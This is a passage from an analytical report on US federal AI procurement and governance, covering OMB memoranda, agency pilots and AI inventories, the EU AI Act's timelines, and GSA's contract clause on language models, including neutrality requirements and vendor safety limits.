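| December 2026 | Managers decide to extend | Finish the full test and impact assessment before the pilot exemption ends | A year of work organised around the tool |
| February 2027 | All 50 offices start using it | All seven practices, without the exemption | The option years and a national rollout |

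The agency has no firm duty to complete the full test and impact assessment until the tool has been used on claimants for a year. Managers who have already planned the rollout would then have about two months to do both. If the test went badly, they could still stop using the tool, but caseworkers might have to relearn the old process and the agency might have a backlog of claims.

If the agency had invited bids in August 2025 instead, the contract might contain none of the terms in M-25-22. The agency would not have to include them until it exercised its option. An option normally extends a contract on terms already agreed, so adding protections would require the vendor's consent at a time when the agency plainly wanted to keep the product.

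Managers might also call the second year another pilot. A rollout to all 50 offices is hard to describe as "limited", but another year in 15 offices would be easier to defend, since OMB sets no maximum.

The agency could avoid much of this by running the software on old claims before the pilot, without showing the results to caseworkers. It already knows how it decided those claims and which decisions people successfully appealed. This test wouldn't affect anyone's benefits. The agency could also make the option depend on a second test using claims from the pilot.

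### A fraud pilot at the Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA) expanded a fraud-detection pilot within about six months. In January 2026 it signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir for a "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The software was meant to find fraud in pandemic loans. In July, SBA (2026) announced a new phase that "formalizes" the pilot and uses Palantir's software to flag anomalies, produce leads for investigators and help recover money.

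SBA officially paused its use of AI while it revised its policies. GAO (2026) reports that the pause was still in force in April, except for seven projects at or before the pilot stage. SBA therefore allowed these projects to continue before it had finished revising its policies.

SBA's inspector general reported in September that the Palantir pilot was missing from the agency's public AI inventory. SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the software could flag loans as fraudulent.

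The inspector general has the stronger case, because OMB's list expressly includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The managers could reply that a lead is not a decision if an investigator checks it properly. Whether investigators can do that depends on how many leads each has to check. By July, SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers in five states, barring them from future SBA loans. It has not said how many of these suspensions, if any, began with Palantir's software.

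SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, which include a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

### What agencies reported

Agencies other than DOD and the intelligence agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies in the 2025 inventory, up 105% from 2024. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a smaller increase, probably because it uses a later, higher total for 2024. Most of the 2025 uses were pilots or not yet deployed.

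High-impact uses made up 12% of the inventory, down from about 16% for the equivalent categories in 2024. NASA accounts for part of the drop, but less than half. It began reporting research projects and went from 18 uses to 425, almost none of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be between 13% and 14%. Agencies also decided that 110 of their reported uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. Many of them said the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision.

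The inventories show little about the safety of pilots. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directs agencies to list pilots but requires details of testing, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses. M-25-21 also directs agencies to publish their reasons for deciding that a use is not high-impact. The 2025 guidance calls for the reasons behind waivers, but its list of inventory questions has no field for the reasons a use was judged not high-impact.

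FedScoop found that most agencies' plans for following M-25-21 put the chief AI officer in charge of tracking high-impact uses, but that the plans differed in how thoroughly they assessed each use. The National Archives decided to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Many agencies were not ready when the April 2026 deadline arrived. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes a mixture of compliance, delay and relabelling:

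- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the safety details for 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.
- NASA had one high-impact use, for which it had not finished the monitoring plan or the independent review.
- The Department of Energy decided that two Microsoft Copilot tools at a laboratory were not high-impact after all.
- The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not published updates.

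Relabelling a system can be legitimate. A general office assistant such as Copilot may never have belonged in the high-impact group, and OMB asked agencies to take tools that weren't ready out of use.

Some later changes at the Department of Homeland Security are harder to defend. The department updated its AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE changed a licence-plate tool's status from deployed to pilot, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the tool's safety entries, which had all read "in-progress". Customs and Border Protection also removed the safety information for a traveller identity tool after deciding that it was not high-impact.

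However, the same update shows that the department raised one airport screening tool to high-impact and retired a tool that ICE had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. The department did not say whether OMB's rules led to the retirement.

Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document search tool, although it did not consider the tool high-impact. An agency that calls a tool a pilot or "not high-impact" has less to explain than one that requests a waiver, so the number of waivers is a poor measure of how many tools skip the minimum practices.

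### Tests without a standard, lessons without a record

OMB can require a test, but federal measurement officials told GAO that no universal test for AI exists yet because the services are so varied and complex. Two agencies could therefore test the same product differently, reach opposite conclusions and both comply.

A universal test might not be enough. FEMA staff expected their damage-assessment model to make mistakes in regions that looked different from those in its training images. An agency would find such a weakness only by testing the model on images from the places where it planned to use it. M-25-22 sensibly requires independent evaluations to use data the agency has chosen. The data should resemble real use and stay hidden from the vendor, so the vendor cannot tune its product to the test.

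Agencies could save each other work by sharing these tests and results, but M-25-22 says only that they "should" contribute to GSA's shared repository. Staff at the four agencies GAO checked did not record lessons systematically because no policy required it, so the choice of "should" rather than "must" seems to matter.

GAO's finding may already be out of date because GAO examined policies in force in September 2025, three months before OMB's deadline for updating them. All four agencies later accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to record lessons, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to revise its guidance by July 2026.

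### High-risk systems already in use in Europe

The European Union's AI Act gives existing systems much more time than M-25-21 does. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The main duties for such systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

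A high-risk system already in use when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on August 2, 2030, even if they haven't changed. A European agency that introduced the benefits-screening tool in November 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply, but if it waited until January 2028, it would have to comply from the first day. This gives agencies and vendors a reason to install systems just before the duties start.

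In Europe, using an unchanged tool in more offices would probably not count as a significant design change. But OMB counts a major change in the scope of use as a significant modification, and M-25-21 requires agencies to plan a reassessment after such a change.

The AI Act is stricter about trials. It generally limits real-world tests of unfinished high-risk systems to six months, extendable once by up to six more. OMB could add a similar limit to its pilot exemption so that an agency could not avoid the full safety practices by renewing a trial indefinitely.

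The European duties will also be harder to remove. The AI Act is binding law, and lawmakers had to amend it to postpone the deadlines. A future OMB director could replace M-25-21 with another memorandum, just as M-25-21 replaced its predecessor after about a year. M-25-21 also states that it creates no rights for the public, so someone whose claim was wrongly rejected by an untested tool would need some other law to challenge the decision.

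## Contract clauses that set standards for language models

The Biden administration issued a memorandum on buying AI, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), known as M-24-18, on September 24, 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-22 on April 3, after only six months (Department of Energy, 2026).

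M-24-18 had little time to take effect. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to bring existing contracts into compliance if the AI system could affect people's rights or safety. For other AI, the memorandum applied only when an agency invited bids or exercised an option at least 180 days after OMB issued it. That period ended on March 23, 2025, so the rules covered most ordinary AI purchases for only 11 days.

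Memorandum M-24-18 bound only agencies, so replacing it did not cancel contract terms that vendors had already accepted. If a vendor agreed in November 2024 to let an agency test its system, the agency keeps that right until the contract ends or the two sides change it. But M-24-18 no longer requires the agency to ask for that right in its next contract. It is unclear how many contracts gained such terms before the memorandum was replaced.

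M-25-22 kept much of the wording of M-24-18, the memorandum it replaced, including its main exclusions and 180-day delay. A new administration can replace a memorandum quickly, but its staff may still start from the old text.

### From an executive order to a contract

In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also prohibits developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

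OMB turned these principles into contract requirements on December 11, in memorandum M-26-04 (Vought, 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). The memorandum covers every language model an agency buys, however the agency uses it, and has no exemption for pilots. An agency must therefore ask for documents on neutrality even when it can postpone the full safety test.

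M-26-04 also covers older contracts more fully than M-25-22 does. It took effect immediately and expressly covers new orders, so an agency cannot avoid it by ordering on a contract that another office signed years ago. Under the memo, agencies should also amend existing language model contracts where practicable, at the latest before exercising an option to extend them.

When inviting bids, an agency must ask the vendor for at least:

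- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the model,
- a summary "card" for the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores,
- guides for users, and
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Developers typically write use policies and model cards for all their customers, so these minimum requirements add little work. An agency can ask for more if it needs to, for example when the public will use the model. It might request the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's question), details of content filters, or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask whether the vendor changed the model to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.

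Each agency judges for itself whether a model complies. In its memorandum, OMB advises agencies to make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation such as a biased answer.

OMB does not name a test that models must pass, but it mentions "prompt pairs" on political topics as one way for vendors to look for bias. For example, a tester might ask a model for the best case for raising a tax, then for the best case for cutting it, and compare the two answers for length, tone and accuracy. OMB does not say how many pairs to use, which topics to cover or how large a difference counts as a failure.

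A pass mark would be hard to set because the two principles, truthfulness and neutrality, can conflict. For example, if one party makes a false claim about a tax, a truthful model should not treat both sides alike. Tests of a model's answers also cannot show whether its developers biased it intentionally, which is part of what the order prohibits.

DOD issued its own templates on October 20, 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three of them. One is a form on which the office that wants a model chooses which documents to request. The other two provide wording for bid invitations and contracts. Officials must apply the principles but can tailor the wording to the risk of each purchase.

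An attachment to DOD's memo repeats OMB's sentence about how much information to expect from different suppliers almost word for word, replacing "vendor" with "contractor". Harper mentions no required test or passing score in the DOD templates. OMB only encourages agencies to apply the principles to national security systems, so the language models inside Maven may be exempt.

### GSA's clause for catalogue contracts

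GSA spent most of 2026 writing a more detailed clause. It released a first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March and a revised draft in June. The final clause took effect on October 19 as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its standard regulations before it completes formal rulemaking. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts on November 6.

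Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compare the two drafts, and Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the final text. The main changes were these:

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI that a contractor supplies or uses in the work | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products | Products in which a language model is a material feature, including document and office tools |
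| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the principles | A duty to "ensure" that the model follows them | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, with no list of principles |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Vendors must "maximize" their use of US-controlled models | Vendors need not pass foreign-control terms down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Suspending use | Until the vendor resolves the problem | Until the vendor resolves the problem | At any time |
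| Costs the vendor owes for shutting the system down after a breach | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a percentage set in each contract | Up to 25% of the order |

The limit on shutdown costs makes that remedy almost worthless for promotional offers. If an agency put the clause in a $0.47 order for Gemini and later terminated the order for a breach, Google would owe at most 12 cents. On a $1.2 million order, the limit would be $300,000, which could pay for some retraining and new software connections.

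The terms on data changed less. The government owns what its staff enter and what the model produces. Vendors may not use this material to train models or guide their marketing, and they must delete it when the contract ends. The final clause also covers records that reveal how the government works. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one country could point to a planned operation even if no single question did.

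The March draft protected strongly against lock-in by requiring vendors to let agencies export their conversation histories, uploaded documents and knowledge bases in an open format, complete enough for another system to rebuild them. This would reduce the switching cost but not remove it.

**Model updates.** The March draft required vendors to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a new major version for at least 30 days, and a minor one for at least 15, before retiring the old model. Zava (2026) writes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause still combines notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. Thirty days is enough for an agency to repeat a test it has ready, but probably too short to design a good one.

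The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities. Both drafts let it keep the test questions secret, but the June draft added a requirement to reveal its benchmarks if it penalises a vendor for bias. That seems a fair compromise, since a vendor can hardly contest a result without seeing the questions.

### Permitted uses and vendors' safety limits

GSA's first draft AI clause came close to giving civilian agencies the "any lawful use" terms that Anthropic had just refused at DOD. It would have licensed agencies to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests based on the vendor's own policies. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, GSA released the draft after the government's public break with Anthropic.

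GSA's draft also said that vendors would not have to retrain a model or change its weights. A request may be refused because a separate filter blocks it or because the model learned in training to decline it. The draft would have required vendors to switch off policy-based filters for agencies but let them leave trained refusals in place. A vendor that wanted to keep a safety limit would have had a reason to train it into the model, where it could affect every customer.

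GSA dropped the broad licence and the ban on refusals in June. Pullin and colleagues report that agencies could then use a system only for the purposes defined in the contract or order. Will describes the final clause and does not report that either term returned. Vendors must still report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails.

The final clause overrides any conflicting vendor policy or terms of service, according to Wiley. How far a vendor's safety limits still apply may therefore depend on how the contract defines the work. A limit on surveillance would not conflict with a contract for summarising public comments. If an agency ordered a model specifically to search people's communications, the vendor would have to resolve the conflict before signing or decline the order.

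### The objections and what they changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Palantir wanted it to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA moved toward Nvidia's position by applying the clause only to subcontractors that handle government data.

Several companies and trade groups objected to "flow-down" terms, which require the main contractor to impose the government's conditions on its suppliers. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called these terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Such a developer may have no contract with the government and may not know that a federal supplier uses its model. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to drop its foreign-origin restrictions on open-source components. GSA exempted open-source components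 from the foreign-control terms, along with models whose developers publish the code and training data, but it did not exempt models whose developers publish only the weights.

Civil liberties groups opposed the neutrality requirement too. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups made it one of their main concerns. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, welcomed GSA's retreat and called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

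GSA did not remove it completely. An agency can still ask for documents about the Unbiased AI Principles and test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the remaining wording left some room for officials to put political pressure on vendors, though much less than before. M-26-04 still applies, so a contract with GSA's milder clause may need more terms to satisfy OMB.

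### Should governments regulate AI through contracts?

Contracts let a government act quickly. OMB turned the executive order into purchasing requirements in less than five months, while the European Union had to postpone its main duties for high-risk AI. Contracts can also set detailed terms, such as a seven-day deadline for reporting weaker guardrails or a required format for exported data.

The federal government also has considerable bargaining power because GSA negotiates for many agencies at once. But that power is limited because vendors sell some chatbots to agencies for less than a dollar and would lose little immediate revenue by withdrawing. In the GSA negotiations, vendors won a narrower licence, a cap on costs and exceptions for open-source software.

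The main objection is that Congress never voted on these standards. GSA invited comments twice and changed the clause substantially in response. But officials chose which objections to accept, and a company or advocacy group with lawyers can take part much more easily than someone whose benefits depend on the model.

Contract rules can also be uneven. In *One Bad NOFO?*, Bateyko and Levy (2025) studied a related case, federal grants, which OMB's AI memoranda do not cover. They searched 40,514 grant notices from 2009 to 2024 and found 407 opportunities that funded AI or encouraged its use. Only nine grant programs had review criteria or conditions specific to AI. Many of the grants were for research, where special conditions may be unnecessary, but others supported AI in policing, education and health care.

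One example shows both the weakness and the value of this approach. The Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for security cameras in public housing, and some housing officials used them with facial recognition to track tenants. This broke no rule because the department had not thought to write one. The department then banned automated surveillance in future grants without needing a new law, but the ban did not cover grants it had already made.

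Enforcement is another problem. An agency that cannot easily switch vendors may tolerate a breach, and people harmed by the model usually cannot enforce the contract because they are not parties to it. A vague clause also lets officials threaten a vendor they dislike. GSA's right to suspend a model at any time increases this risk because the clause does not tie suspension to a failed test.

The rules are also easy to reverse. M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it, and GSA can rescind its clause. This makes it easier to drop a standard that turns out badly, but it gives vendors less reason to invest in meeting one that may soon disappear.

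Contracts seem best suited to things the buyer needs and can check, such as data exports, advance notice of model changes and access for testing. They are less suited to deciding what counts as political neutrality or how far the government may use AI for surveillance. People outside the contract have a strong interest in those questions, and the answers should not depend on which official is buying.

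### Government versions and models for everyone

A government rule is most likely to affect a vendor's other customers when a separate government version would be expensive. A vendor can easily give federal agencies their own system prompt. But if a rule requires different training, the vendor would have to build, test and update two models, so it might change the model for all its customers.

The current rules mostly let vendors comply by changing a model's instructions and filters, which is cheaper than retraining it. M-26-04 calls for documents and lists customisable instructions and filters among the controls a vendor can describe. GSA's final clause mentions how vendors "design, train, and configure" a model, but it requires only reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, which most vendors would say they already make. Vendors therefore have little reason to retrain the models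 they sell to everyone.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether any vendor has done so anyway. Companies update their models often and rarely explain every change in training. If a chatbot's political answers shifted after July 2025, the cause could be the executive order, complaints from private customers or an unrelated improvement in accuracy. Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving the same prompt pairs to a vendor's federal and public versions and comparing the results with answers saved before the order. A difference between the two current versions would suggest a government-only change. If both had shifted in the same way, the order might have influenced the public model, but researchers would still have to rule out other causes.

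Private buyers may see the wording of GSA's clause in their own contracts before they see any change in the models. Zava recommends that companies copy the clause's structure when they renew their AI contracts, so that they can test a new model before they lose the old one. This recommendation comes from a single blog post, published five weeks after the clause took effect, and Zava warns private buyers not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power. But a vendor that has already set up a trial period for federal agencies could offer one to other customers at little extra cost.
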